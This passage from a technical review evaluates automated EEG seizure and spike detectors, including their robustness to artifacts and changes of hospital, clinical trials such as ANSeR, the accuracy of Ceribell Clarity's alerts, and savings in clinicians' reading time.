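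The models did much worse on adults from Siena, where the area under the ROC curve fell from above 0.99 to between 0.83 and 0.86. The most sensitive model found 35 of 37 seizures, but its specificity was 83 percent, which means it wrongly marked about 17 percent of the seizure-free windows, the equivalent of ten minutes in every hour. The models that kept their specificity at 97 or 98 percent found only 59 to 65 percent of the seizures. Rehman and Mun say that overlapping windows and the removal of most non-seizure data may have inflated their Boston results, and they ask for real-time tests before anyone uses the system.

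### Artifacts, equipment and age

A new hospital uses different amplifiers, filters and electrode practices, and its patients are often of a different age. Rehman and Mun list several differences between the Boston and Siena datasets. The Boston recordings store the voltage between pairs of electrodes, while the Siena recordings store the voltage between each electrode and a common reference, which changes the shape and size of the waves. Mains hum is at 60 cycles per second in the US and 50 in Italy, so the two datasets need different filters. The Boston patients were children and young people with many kinds of epilepsy, and the Siena patients were adults with focal epilepsy that drugs had failed to control.

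Some detectors cannot run on some unfamiliar recordings. Mohammadi and Zarei could not test SeizureTransformer or EventNet on the Boston collection because both require a separate signal from each electrode. The collection stores only the differences between electrodes, and the separate signals cannot be recovered from them.

Detectors that did run on recordings from other hospitals mostly failed by raising too many false alarms. One trained on the Boston children found 77 percent of the seizures in the Siena adults, with 140 false positives per 24 hours. Another, trained at Temple, found 76 percent of the seizures in the Boston children, with 74 false positives per 24 hours. Because age, equipment and hospital all changed at once, these tests cannot show which mattered most.

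To separate the causes, Mohammadi and Zarei took recordings that their four detectors could handle and altered them in one way at a time. They used 30 settings to simulate filters, lost electrodes, cheap analogue-to-digital converters, mains hum, sudden spikes from movement and the slow drift of a drying electrode. Six more settings were adversarial, meaning tiny changes calculated to push a particular detector towards the wrong answer.

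The drying electrode was the most worrying alteration because it cut one detector's sensitivity from 57 to 6 percent without the burst of false positives that might have alerted someone. One plausible reason is that two of the four networks rescale each channel by its overall variability, so a large, slow drift can shrink the rest of the trace, including seizures. Other alterations delayed the remaining detections by up to 62 seconds. Adversarial changes of 5 to 10 percent of the signal's amplitude lowered F1 by as much as 0.57. Such changes will not arise by accident on a ward, but their effect shows that many of the detectors' decisions lie close to the threshold.

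A detector's accuracy on clean recordings did not predict how well it withstood these changes. The detectors also gave little warning of failure. For two of them, Mohammadi and Zarei again compared repeated runs with random parts of the detector switched off, and the runs agreed less in only about a quarter of the failures. Simulated faults are cleaner than real ones, and real electrodes fail in several ways at once, so these results expose weaknesses better than they predict how often a hospital would encounter them.

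Sverrisson and Guðmundsson tested their detector on 49 people whom Kvikna Medical, an Icelandic EEG company, had recorded at home for several days. It found 47 percent of the seizures with 6.5 false positives per 24 hours, a worse balance of sensitivity and false positives than in the Leuven or Siena recordings. Unfamiliar equipment is an unlikely explanation, because the training data included seizures recorded in the homes of 254 of the company's patients. A few recordings produced a disproportionate share of the false positives, typically in stretches where an electrode had come loose. Software that detected failing electrodes and excluded those stretches could remove many of these false positives, but any seizures there would go unexamined unless someone read the stretches by eye. Some of the other false positives were real seizures that the human reviewers had missed.

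### Do newer methods close the gap?

The detector in that study, LookAroundNet, copies a habit of human readers, who look at the surrounding pages before deciding about a suspicious stretch. It judges 16 seconds of EEG at a time but also sees the 32 seconds before and the 32 seconds after. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson also built an ensemble, which averages the scores of three versions: one that looks back, one that looks ahead and one that does both. Each cell gives sensitivity, then false positives per 24 hours:

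| Recordings | SeizureTransformer | LookAroundNet | LookAroundNet ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 57%, 19 | 74%, 13 | 69%, 3.4 |
| Siena | (used in training) | 69%, 3.2 | 63%, 0.8 |
| SeizeIT1, Leuven | 38%, 0.9 | 59%, 1.7 | 49%, 0.4 |
| Kvikna, home | not tested | 47%, 6.5 | 38%, 2.5 |

On the Leuven recordings, which neither detector had trained on, the ensemble found more seizures than the challenge winner and made fewer than half as many false positives. It also used a much smaller network, with 1.4 million parameters compared with the winner's 41 million. The ensemble still missed half the seizures there and more than 60 percent of those at home. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson did not test it on the Filadelfia recordings, so it can't be compared directly with the 28 in the challenge. Sverrisson worked for a company linked to Kvikna Medical during part of the study.

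Giving the detector more seconds of context improved the results on every test set, whether those seconds came before or after the event, but going beyond about 128 seconds added little. Using the seconds after the event delays a live alert by the same amount. Averaging the three versions removed more false positives than giving one version more context, which fits the suggestion from the challenge that different programs make different mistakes.

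Adding Kvikna's 254 patients to the Temple training data gave the best overall results, whereas adding Siena's 14 raised sensitivity but also greatly increased false positives. This design misses seizures shorter than 8 seconds, which make up about 15 percent of those in the Temple test set, because it labels a 16-second stretch as a seizure only if seizure activity fills more than half of it.

Other new detectors predict the start and end of each event directly, whereas most older ones score every window of the recording and then join the windows into events. *DANCE* (2026) reports the best result so far on the Temple seizures with this approach, and *NeuroDETR* (2026) then beat it on all eight datasets that *NeuroDETR* used, only one of which concerns seizures. Neither result shows much about how well the detectors would work at a new hospital, because both were trained on Temple's recordings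 and tested on other Temple patients. The scores are also hard to compare with older ones. On the same Temple test set, EventNet has an F1 of 13 percent in *NeuroDETR*, 59 percent under the SzCORE rules and 71 percent in the audit by Mohammadi and Zarei, who pooled the patients.

General-purpose language models can now attempt seizure detection without being trained for it. *EEGAgentBench* (Wu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on 280 Boston recordings of up to four hours, using ten signal-analysis tools. The models had to locate possible seizures from measurements they requested, such as the power in a frequency band or the asymmetry between the two sides of the head, without seeing the traces. GPT-5.6-sol did best, with an F1 of about 55 percent. GPT-5.5 reached 53 percent, up from only 7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.4.

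These scores are not comparable with those from the challenge because Wu and colleagues balanced the recordings and removed the easiest ones. The models may also have been trained on the Boston annotations, which have been public for years. The agents had trouble gathering evidence consistently over long recordings, which matters on a monitoring unit, where patients stay for days.

A detector can also adapt to the individual patient. Goldblum and colleagues used recordings from their 13 patients to simulate a detector that retrained itself every three hours, treating the minutes around each press of the patient's alarm button as a seizure and everything else as normal. Retraining cut false alarms by 77 percent over the stay without reducing sensitivity. When the labels came from patients' answers in the phone app, false alarms fell by about as much, but only six patients had given usable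 answers and the reduction could have been due to chance.

The method's weak point is that it relies on patients to label their own seizures. People often do not know that they have had a seizure, and most of these six patients had confirmed none of theirs through the app. A detector that learns from its patient could start treating the unnoticed seizures as normal, and those are the ones ward staff most need software to find. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tried sending the uncertain cases to an EEG technician. With the technician's labels, false alarms fell by 87 percent, but every new patient required some expert time.

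## What happens when a seizure detector guides treatment at the bedside?

In a monitoring unit, a specialist eventually reviews whatever the detector marks, but in intensive care, emergency departments and newborn units, a doctor or nurse may have to act on an alert before any specialist has seen the EEG. Kamousi, Karunakaran and colleagues (2020) report in *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care* that about 30 percent of critical-care patients with an altered mental state have seizures, mostly without outward signs. A conventional EEG often takes hours to arrange.

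Without an EEG, doctors have to guess whether a patient is having a seizure. They start treatment for status epilepticus with a benzodiazepine, a sedative that also stops seizures and works best in the first minutes. If the seizures continue, they may add other drugs and finally an anaesthetic, which requires a ventilator. In a review of rapid EEG, *From prehospital care to the emergency department*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) list slowed breathing, low blood pressure and avoidable intubation among the harms of treating someone who is not having a seizure. Waiting is also risky, because status epilepticus gets harder to stop and can injure the brain.

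Seizures are even harder to identify by eye in newborns. Newborns make many repetitive movements that are not seizures, and most of their seizures appear only on the EEG. After a dose of medication, the movements caused by a seizure may stop while the electrical seizure continues.

### A randomised trial in newborns

The best evidence on bedside detection comes from a trial of ANSeR, the Algorithm for Neonatal Seizure Recognition. Pavel, Rennie and colleagues (2020), in *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition*, enrolled 264 babies born at or near term, all with suspected seizures or a high risk of them, at eight hospitals in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. Every baby had continuous EEG displayed at the cot. For half of them, a laptop also plotted the probability of a seizure and sounded an alarm when it passed 0.5.

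Each hour, staff recorded on a form whether the baby had had a seizure. Two experts later read every recording without knowing which group the baby was in, and a seizure counted only if their marks overlapped by at least 30 seconds. The trial therefore measured how well staff recognised seizures with and without the software, not how well the software did alone. These were the primary outcomes in the 258 babies analysed:

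| Primary outcome | With ANSeR | Without ANSeR |
|---|---|---|
| Babies with seizures whom staff recognised | 26 of 32 (81%) | 34 of 38 (89%) |
| Babies without seizures whom staff classified correctly | 81 of 96 (84%) | 82 of 92 (89%) |
| Babies classified as having seizures who had none | 15 of 41 (37%) | 10 of 44 (23%) |
| Hours with seizures that staff recognised | 177 of 268 (66%) | 177 of 391 (45%) |
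| Hours recorded as having seizures that had none | 97 of 247 (39%) | 80 of 214 (37%) |

Only the improvement in recognised seizure hours was statistically significant, at 20.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 3.6 to 37.1). This was somewhat less than the 25 points the trial was designed to detect. Staff with the software were no better at identifying which babies had seizures, and the small difference favoured staff without it.

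The way the trial counted recognised seizure hours may partly explain the gain. Staff knew which babies had the software and may have filled in those babies' forms more carefully. An hour also counted as recognised if staff gave an antiseizure drug in that hour or the next, even if the form was blank. This was sensible for a busy ward, but staff who gave drugs more readily would appear to recognise more seizures.

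The secondary outcomes covered seizure activity and drug use. Babies with seizures had a median total of 32 minutes of seizures with the software and 47 minutes without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pavel and colleagues called a drug inappropriate if the baby had no confirmed seizure in the hour it was given or the hour before. Among babies with seizures, 12 of 32 in the software group received at least one inappropriate drug, compared with 12 of 38 in the other group. Among babies who never had a seizure, the figures were 10 of 96 and 4 of 92.

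The trial was too small to establish Pavel and colleagues' conclusion that ANSeR is safe and did not lead to unnecessary medication. Among babies without seizures, the confidence interval for the difference in the share treated runs from 0.3 percentage points lower with the software to 13.5 points higher. At the upper end, the software would cause about one extra baby in every seven to receive a drug for seizures the baby didn't have.

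An analysis that the team added after the trial found a larger benefit at weekends, when staff recognised 73 percent of seizure hours with the software and 37 percent without it. On weekdays the figures were 64 and 47 percent. The hospitals had more EEG expertise during the week, so the software may help most where experts are scarce. But only 23 babies had seizures at a weekend, and all eight hospitals were experienced with EEG, so that possibility needs testing in hospitals without that experience.

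The team set a cautious alarm threshold because they feared that staff would silence an alarm that was often wrong. In earlier tests, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 had raised the share of seizures detected from 53 to 75 percent, but it had also raised false alarms from about one a day to about nine.

The Wellcome Trust and Science Foundation Ireland funded the ANSeR trial by Pavel and colleagues, and the manufacturer Nihon Kohden provided EEG monitors. The children were still being followed up when the trial was published. Four years later, it was still the only randomised trial of a newborn seizure detector, according to the review *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*. Ceribell's clearance for newborns in November 2025 drew on EEGs from more than 700 babies, as Fornari Caprara, Rissardo and colleagues (2026) report in *Point-of-Care EEG for Non-Convulsive Seizure and Status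 Epilepticus*. That sample is far larger than ANSeR's, but scoring recordings can't show how nurses and doctors will respond to the alerts.

### How Clarity measures seizure burden

In adults, much of the research concerns Ceribell's system. A nurse fastens a headband with ten electrodes around the patient's head in about five minutes, and the recorder sends the EEG to a server that runs the Clarity software. Kamousi and colleagues describe how the first version worked:

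1. The software cuts the recording into ten-second pieces and measures features such as the power in each frequency band, the regularity of the waves and the similarity between channels.
2. It labels each piece as seizure or not seizure.
3. It calculates the share of the last five minutes that it has labelled as seizure. This is the seizure burden.
4. It repeats the calculation every ten seconds and alerts staff to possible status epilepticus when the burden reaches 90 percent.

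Five minutes contain 30 ten-second pieces, so each piece marked as seizure adds 3.3 percentage points to the burden. A burden of 10 percent means 30 seconds of seizure activity, 50 percent means two and a half minutes, and 90 percent means four and a half. A few seconds of chewing can raise the burden slightly but won't trigger an alert. But the software also can't send an alert until it has found four and a half minutes of seizure activity.

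The five-minute window also misses some kinds of status epilepticus. The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's definition includes seizures that fill at least 20 percent of an hour. A patient who has a two-minute seizure every ten minutes meets this definition, but the burden in any five-minute window never rises above 40 percent. Newer versions of Clarity therefore run a second monitor, which looks for ten minutes of continuous seizure activity or for seizures that fill at least 20 percent of any hour.

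### How often are Clarity's alerts right?

Ceribell staff took part in the largest evaluations. Kamousi and colleagues tested the software on 353 patients from six US hospitals, using agreement between at least two neurologists as the reference standard. Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, tested version 7 on 604 recordings, each read by five to seven experts. Parvizi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Accuracy of Seizure Burden Monitoring and Detection of Status Epilepticus*, tested version 8 on 1,340 recordings. Five of the six authors work for Ceribell. The last two studies probably overlap, because *Evaluating the Performance of Clarity AI Algorithm in Measuring Seizure Burden*, an abstract on the 1,340 recordings, mentions a subset of 604 with the same level of agreement among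 experts.

Hospitals have also checked the alerts on their own patients. The AccuRASE study used three blinded reviewers and consecutive recordings from Yale New Haven Hospital and two affiliated hospitals. Practical Neurology's *Rapid Response EEG Shows Class II Evidence for Reliably Detecting Status Epilepticus* (2025) summarises the results and names no funder. Luo and colleagues describe Richard and colleagues' study of emergency patients with an unexplained change in mental state. *AI-Based Detection of Seizure and Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus in a Community Hospital* (Shivamurthy, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2025), funded by Ceribell, compared the software's readings with the original EEG reports of 166 patients.

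The table gives the results for status epilepticus at the 90 percent alert, including the second monitor in versions 7 and 8. Some counts are calculated from published percentages.

| Study | Recordings | With status epilepticus | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamousi and colleagues | 353 | 9 | 9 | 24 | 27% |
| AccuRASE | 235 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| Richard and colleagues | 103 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
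| Shivamurthy and colleagues | 166 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Alsherbini and colleagues | 604 | 8 | 7 | 36 | 16% |
| Parvizi and colleagues | 1,340 | 25 | 24 | 69 | 26% |

In every study, most of the alerts were wrong by the experts' standard. This happened even with a specificity of 93 to 97 percent, because at most 3 percent of the recordings contained status epilepticus.

Sensitivity is less certain because there were so few cases. Detecting nine out of nine cases is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 66 percent. AccuRASE's three out of seven is much worse than version 8's 24 out of 25, but the AccuRASE recordings date from 2019 to 2021, and the software has changed since then.

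The answer also depends on which experts set the standard. When Alsherbini and colleagues formed every possible panel of three from their five experts, the panels identified status epilepticus in as few as 4 recordings and as many as 18. Clarity was more sensitive than the typical expert but less specific. Measured against the majority of the other experts, the median expert wrongly identified status epilepticus in 1.3 percent of the recordings without it, and Clarity did so in 6.5 percent.

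The headband has no electrodes over the top of the head, so it may not record a seizure confined to that area. The experts read the same headband recordings as the software, so these evaluations did not count a seizure as missed if the headband failed to record it. Luo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which EEG with eight to ten electrodes had a pooled sensitivity of about 75 percent for seizures.

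The software failed more seriously in patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest. In 2023, Villamar and colleagues tested version 4 of Clarity on 21 of these patients. Four had seizures, including two in status epilepticus, and the software detected none of them, according to *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care*. Clarity's developers replied that it was never meant to replace trained clinicians (Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023, *Gaining Clarity on the Claritɣ Algorithm*). That reply is of little help to a hospital that has nobody to read the EEG at night. Fornari Caprara and colleagues report that version 7 improved detection after cardiac arrest.

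Lower thresholds catch shorter seizures but produce many more false positives. In *Bedside to Bytes*, a Stanford study done without a specific grant, Lau, Sumaquero and Graber (2025) examined 16 overnight recordings. They counted any seizure burden above 3.33 percent as positive, which means at least two ten-second pieces. Sensitivity was 100 percent and specificity 46 percent, which implies that all three recordings with seizures were positive, as were seven of the 13 without. The study is too small to support much confidence in the perfect sensitivity.

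Some false positives have simple causes. In an unfunded study, *Utility of Rapid-Response EEG's Seizure Detection Algorithm*, Sheikh, Haynes and colleagues (2025) reviewed 83 recordings from a Virginia hospital with no neurologist of its own. Fast blinking, chewing and electrode faults produced false seizure burden readings between 20 and 90 percent. At the 90 percent threshold, specificity was 97 percent, and the remaining false positives came from large, slow background waves. Nearly half of the patients were awake and in their normal mental state, which made status epilepticus unlikely and chewing more likely.

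A low seizure burden is more useful than a high one, though less useful than the published figures suggest. In AccuRASE, a burden of 10 percent or less had a negative predictive value of 99 percent for status epilepticus. But only 3 percent of the patients had status epilepticus, so a program that never raised an alert would have had a negative predictive value of 97 percent. Kamousi and colleagues looked at seizures of any length and found that two of the 179 patients with a burden of zero had seizures, both shorter than 30 seconds.

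Ceribell's competitors have published less. Fornari Caprara and colleagues describe NeuroPulse, which runs encevis technology on a full set of electrodes. In 81 acute-care patients, its results matched 83 percent of the experts' positive findings and 91 percent of their negative ones. Natus BrainWatch uses Persyst 15, and formal studies of its effect on patients are still to come.

### Patterns that may or may not need treatment

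Many of Clarity's false alerts come from patterns that resemble seizures. Critically ill patients often have periodic discharges, which are sharp waves that repeat at nearly regular intervals, or long runs of rhythmic slow waves. Some patients have bursts that look exactly like seizures but last less than ten seconds. Moutonnet and colleagues identify these bursts as a particular risk for detectors. Neurologists place such patterns on the ictal–interictal continuum, the range of activity that is neither clearly a seizure nor clearly something else.

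Doctors disagree about which of these patterns to treat. *Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns and Seizures in Hypoxic–Ischemic Encephalopathy* gives the example of discharges on both sides of the brain that repeat one to two and a half times a second without evolving. They raise the risk of seizures and may accompany continuing brain injury, but they are not always seizures. A doctor can test this by giving an antiseizure drug. If the EEG improves and the patient becomes more alert, the pattern was probably a seizure. An improvement in the EEG alone does not prove it, and patients in a coma after a lack of oxygen almost never wake enough to confirm it.

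Clarity's PPV therefore depends heavily on what doctors want to treat. In the study by Kamousi and colleagues, 21 of the 24 false alerts occurred during highly epileptiform patterns, mostly of the disputed kind. If those patients needed treatment, 30 of the 33 alerts were useful, rather than nine. In AccuRASE, PPV rises from 33 to 78 percent when possible status epilepticus counts as a correct result.

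Alsherbini and colleagues point out that only 2 of their 36 false alerts came from recordings in which no expert saw any abnormality, and argue that the others were not "erroneous alarms in any clinically meaningful sense". Their argument is reasonable for the 3 patients with short seizures and arguable for the 17 with highly epileptiform patterns. It is not convincing for the 13 whose main finding was marked slowing, which is common in sedated or very ill people and is not a reason to give antiseizure drugs. An alert for status epilepticus points the doctor towards the wrong treatment in those patients, even if their EEG is abnormal.

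A detector could instead name the pattern. *Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023) describes SPaRCNet, a neural network that separates seizures from periodic discharges and rhythmic slow waves, and patterns on one side of the brain from those on both. The paper's senior author, Brandon Westover, reported that the network did this at least as well as neurologists with specialist training (BIDMC's *Computer Program Identified Seizures with Expert-Accuracy, Researchers Demonstrate*, 2023). Experts often disagree about these patterns, so matching them is a modest standard.

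Clarity gives only a single percentage, whereas a label from SPaRCNet such as "periodic discharges" would let a doctor respond differently than to a seizure. But SPaRCNet was trained on experts' labels for each pattern, which did not record which patients got better with treatment. A doctor using even a perfect version would still have to decide whether to treat.

### What can a false alert lead to?

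The damage depends on whether someone reads the EEG before treatment starts. When the seizure burden is above 90 percent, Kamousi and colleagues suggest treating first and reviewing the EEG urgently afterwards if the doctor already strongly suspected seizures. If suspicion was low, they recommend review first, but allow treatment if nobody is readily available to read the EEG. Luo and colleagues are more cautious and regard the thresholds as a way to decide whose EEG an expert should read first. For burdens between 10 and 90 percent, they want confirmation before anyone gives an anaesthetic, although a first dose of benzodiazepine may be justified.

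The case for treating first is stronger than the PPVs in the table suggest. If version 8 kept its sensitivity of 96 percent and specificity of 94.8 percent, 27 percent of its alerts would be right in a group where 2 percent of patients had status epilepticus, compared with 89 percent among patients in whom doctors put the chance at 30 percent. The second figure would probably be lower in practice, because patients who seem likely to be having seizures also tend to have more of the patterns that mislead the software. A single dose of benzodiazepine may be an acceptable risk at those odds, but an anaesthetic is harder to justify before a reader has reviewed the EEG.

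Under a rule of this kind at Shivamurthy's hospital, staff start treatment and call neurology when the seizure burden reaches 90 percent and suspicion is high. The one patient with non-convulsive status epilepticus received intravenous medication within 30 minutes of the alert. Doctors also treated some of the five patients whose alerts were false by the study's definition, including those with seizures too short to count or with fast periodic discharges. Whether that was overtreatment depends on which patterns need drugs, which is still unsettled.

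The large evaluations of Clarity can't show how often false alerts cause harm, because the researchers compared the software with experts on stored recordings and nobody used the results to choose a treatment. The newborn trial counted inappropriate drug treatments, but didn't count any breathing problems or intubations they caused.

A fair comparison must also include the mistakes doctors make without an EEG. In DECIDE, a study of 164 critically ill patients at five US hospitals, doctors who relied on clinical signs alone suspected seizures in more than a third of the patients who had none, a specificity of 64 percent (*Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures*). If those doctors would otherwise have treated on suspicion, software with a specificity of 95 percent could prevent more needless treatment than it causes. The same software would help much less in a hospital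 where a neurologist reads the EEG within minutes.

### Are seizures found sooner, and do patients do better?

Rapid EEG gets patients recorded sooner. In DECIDE, the median time to start a recording was 5 minutes with the headband and 239 minutes with conventional EEG. Doctors' sensitivity for seizures rose from 78 to 100 percent, and their specificity rose from 64 to 89 percent. Luo and colleagues report that a community hospital where nurses apply the headband cut its median wait from 562 to 74 minutes.

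DECIDE did not use the Clarity detector, so these gains came from the equipment. The doctors listened to the EEG through a function that turns brain waves into sound, and they could also look at the trace. The best evidence that detection software helps staff notice seizures comes from the newborn trial, where both groups had continuous EEG but only one had ANSeR. Staff with ANSeR recognised more hours with seizures, but not more babies with seizures.

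The evidence for changes in treatment is weaker. Doctors in DECIDE changed their plans for 33 of 164 patients, again without a detector. Kozak and colleagues studied 157 emergency patients whose doctors did have Clarity. Doctors stepped up antiseizure drugs in 52 percent of those with seizures or similar activity and in 25 percent of the others. One would hope for this response, but the study had no comparison group without the software, and neurologists were also reading the traces.

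Luo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of four studies with 298 patients, in which rapid EEG reduced unnecessary antiseizure drug use by 26 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 50 points, results varied widely between studies, and the pooled data can't be used to separate the effect of the software from the effect of having an EEG early. The newborn trial does allow that separation, and inappropriate treatment did not fall in it.

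No completed randomised trial has shown that rapid EEG or automated monitoring improves survival, recovery or later seizure control. The most favourable result comes from Desai and colleagues, who compared 283 patients in the SAFER study. Those with rapid EEG spent a median of 3.9 days in intensive care, compared with 8.0 days for the others, and were in better neurological condition when they left hospital, though mortality was similar. But doctors had chosen which kind of EEG each patient got, so the groups may have differed from the start. Doctors in that analysis assessed seizure risk with a clinical score and did not use Clarity.

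Ceribell's *SAFER-EEG Trial* page presents another analysis from the same project, which links a high seizure burden, as measured by Clarity, to worse outcomes in 359 recordings. This suggests that the software measures something important, but severe brain injury is likely to cause both more seizures and worse recovery. The link therefore doesn't show that patients would recover better if staff acted on Clarity's readings.

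In a trial of remote EEG monitoring, Luo and colleagues found more non-convulsive seizures and status epilepticus with continuous recording than with short routine recordings, but no significant difference in deaths or recovery. The trial may have missed a modest benefit. Many of the extra seizures may also have been brief, resistant to treatment, or a sign of brain damage that antiseizure drugs could not reverse.

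## Do detectors save reading time, and what do their errors cost?

Specialists read most EEGs after the recording has ended, so a false positive adds to their reading time but doesn't set off treatment at the bedside. A detector helps these readers if it saves more time than its errors use up and they still reach the right diagnosis.

### How long does reading take?

For decades, developers promised that detectors would save reading time, but hardly anyone had measured how long reading took. Brogger, Eichele and colleagues (2018), in *Visual EEG reviewing times with SCORE EEG*, noted that nobody had published reading and reporting times from routine practice. *Moving the field forward* now gives a median of 13 minutes for a 30-minute routine EEG and a range of 5 minutes to an hour. Abnormalities and artifacts slow the reading.

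Readers spend much less time on each minute of a long recording than of a short one. The same review cites a median of 44 minutes to read 24 hours of abnormal intensive-care EEG when the reader looked only for seizures, and *Automated Long-Term EEG Review* (Koren, Herta and colleagues, 2018) cites 38 minutes. A reader who takes 13 minutes over a half-hour EEG spends 26 seconds on each recorded minute, compared with less than 2 seconds for a reader who takes 44 minutes over a whole day.

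Koren and colleagues tested whether reading time could be shortened further with NeuroTrend, a part of encevis that displays hours of EEG as coloured bands showing where it has found rhythmic patterns. Four experts reviewed 76 six-hour extracts from 20 patients, taking an average of 3.3 minutes per extract, or about 13 minutes per 24 hours of EEG. Compared with an unhurried consensus reading, their average sensitivity for seizure patterns was 87 percent and their average specificity was 82 percent. One expert's sensitivity was only 68 percent, as was another's specificity.

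The time saved is partly due to the study's rules, which limited the experts to five minutes per extract, extendable to seven. Nobody read the same extracts at that speed without the software, so the study can't show how much accuracy the software preserved. Some of the team worked at AIT, which makes encevis.

### Reading only the marks

Kural, Jing and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate identification of EEG recordings with interictal epileptiform discharges*, compared hybrid reading with full reading on 60 recordings of 20 minutes each. Half came from patients with epilepsy, and all contained sharp waves. Three experts with more than ten years' experience first read every recording in full. In later sessions at least two months apart, they judged the marks of encevis, Persyst 13 and SpikeNet1, which the software had sorted into groups. The majority verdict counted:

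| What the experts read | Mean time per recording | Epilepsy patients missed (of 30) | Other patients wrongly called positive (of 30) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 160 s | 2 | 8 | 83% |
| encevis marks | 118 s | 2 | 2 | 93% |
| Persyst marks | 59 s | 7 | 1 | 87% |
| SpikeNet1 marks | 14 s | 13 | 1 | 77% |

The three programs had a specificity of 3 to 63 percent without the experts and 93 to 97 percent with them. Sensitivity with the experts ranged from 57 to 93 percent.

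The experts missed more patients when the hybrid reading was faster. SpikeNet1 marked nothing in 29 of the 60 recordings, so the experts had nothing to review in them, and ten of those patients had epilepsy. Persyst marked real spikes in all 30 patients with epilepsy, but the experts missed seven of them because they rejected the marks.

Kural and colleagues describe hybrid reading as similar in accuracy to full reading. But with 60 patients, the confidence interval for full reading runs from 71 to 92 percent, so the study could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points in either direction. The experts also used their own judgement when they read whole recordings, but had to apply the federation's six criteria to the detector's marks. Kural and colleagues think the criteria probably explain the higher specificity. If so, a hospital could get much of that benefit by applying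 the criteria without buying any software.

The 160 seconds covered only the search for spikes, whereas the 13-minute median also includes assessing the rest of the EEG and writing the report. Reading Persyst's marks saved 101 seconds, which would shorten a 13-minute job by about an eighth if the rest of the work stayed the same.

Detectors can save more time on long recordings. *Ultrafast review of ambulatory EEGs with deep learning* (2023) describes a test on 100 home recordings that averaged 20.6 hours. A neural network picked out two-second stretches that might contain spikes, and an expert used them to decide whether each recording contained any. The expert reviewed all 100 recordings in about four hours and spent less than two minutes each on half of them. The expert's conclusion matched the original report for 97 recordings. Using the marked stretches, the expert missed the spikes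 in the other 3, out of 42 recordings that contained spikes.

According to the paper, the network can cut reading time by a factor of 50 to 75. Reading with the network took an average of 2.4 minutes per recording, so a full reading would have to take two to three hours. Compared with the 44-minute figure from intensive care, the factor is about 18, still a very large saving. But the expert only had to decide whether a recording contained spikes. Another 25 of the recordings were abnormal without containing spikes, and someone would still have to find those abnormalities.

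### Reading a sample as well

Reus, Visser and Cox (2020), in *Using sampled visual EEG review in combination with automated detection software*, tried a compromise that keeps some ordinary reading. At their centre, SEIN, technicians normally go through every recording from beginning to end, and a neurophysiologist reviews what they select. The team took 50 recordings from the monitoring unit, 1,170 hours in all, and made a diagnosis three times:

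1. They read one hour of wakefulness, one hour of sleep, the first half hour after waking, and every moment that the patient or a nurse had marked.
2. They checked Persyst 13's marks for the whole recording.
3. They looked at what the technicians had found in a full reading.

Checking the software's marks changed the diagnosis in three patients, one of whom had a seizure outside the sampled hours. The full reading changed none. Persyst also found a seizure that the technician had missed.

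This is encouraging, but finding no changed diagnoses in 50 recordings is compatible with a true rate of up to 7 percent. The same readers made all three diagnoses and knew what they had concluded before, which may have made them reluctant to revise. Only six patients had epileptic seizures, and Persyst missed some seizures in three of them, including four of the five in one patient. These misses didn't change the diagnosis, but they would matter to a doctor who wanted a seizure count. The method also relies on nurses who watch the patients around the clock, so it may not work for home recordings.

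Persyst made 81 false seizure detections, or 1.7 per 24 hours. Most occurred during chewing or rhythmic blinking and were easy to recognise. Reus and colleagues did not time the technicians' work. Since the fixed samples cover about a tenth of a typical recording, the technicians would probably save a lot of time if the marks were quick to check.

### When does a detector save time?

A detector saves reading time only if

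number of marks × time to check each + reading that remains < time for a full reading

The number of marks includes the correct ones, because the reader has to check those too. The table gives the break-even point for three cases, using the reading times above. The checking times of 10 seconds for a spike and 30 seconds for a seizure are assumptions. The seizure time is longer because the reader has to look at the surrounding pages. In the routine EEG, the remaining five minutes are for assessing the background and writing the report. In the long recordings, they are for reading a two-and-a-half-hour sample at the usual speed.

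| | 30-minute EEG, spikes | 24-hour EEG, spikes | 24-hour EEG, seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading | 13 min | 44 min | 44 min |
| Reading that remains | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Time to check a mark | 10 s | 10 s | 30 s |
| Break-even number of marks | 48 | 234 | 78 |
| Break-even marks per hour | 96 | about 10 | about 3 |

For spikes, the break-even rate is about ten times lower in the 24-hour recording than in a routine EEG, because people read each hour of a long recording much faster. SpikeNet2's 9 false positives per hour would add 45 seconds to the reading of a routine EEG and 36 minutes to that of a 24-hour recording. In the 24-hour recording, marks on 18 true spikes would use up the rest of the time saved. However, the 44-minute reading time is for finding seizures, and a careful search for spikes takes longer. If it took two hours, the break-even point would rise to 690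 marks, or 29 per hour.

At some settings, commercial software exceeds the lower limit through false positives alone. Elsewhere in the thesis, Reus ran several packages on 15 hours of daytime EEG from 30 patients, divided into ten-second pages. Persyst 14 at its default setting marked 215 pages that had no spikes according to the experts' combined verdict. At that rate, a 24-hour recording would have 344 such pages, and checking them would take 57 minutes, longer than the 44 minutes needed for a full reading. Persyst's low setting would produce only 56 such pages, but it found 64 percent of the pages with definite or possible spikes, compared with 82 percent at the default.

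Readers don't have to check every mark. They can stop once they have seen enough convincing spikes to answer the clinical question, or judge a whole group of similar marks at once. Seer Medical, a home-monitoring company, reports on its website that its spike detector cut review time for seven patients by 80 to 99 percent, despite making about one false positive per minute. Shortcuts like these probably explain the saving, because checking 1,440 false marks at 10 seconds each would have taken four hours for each day of recording.

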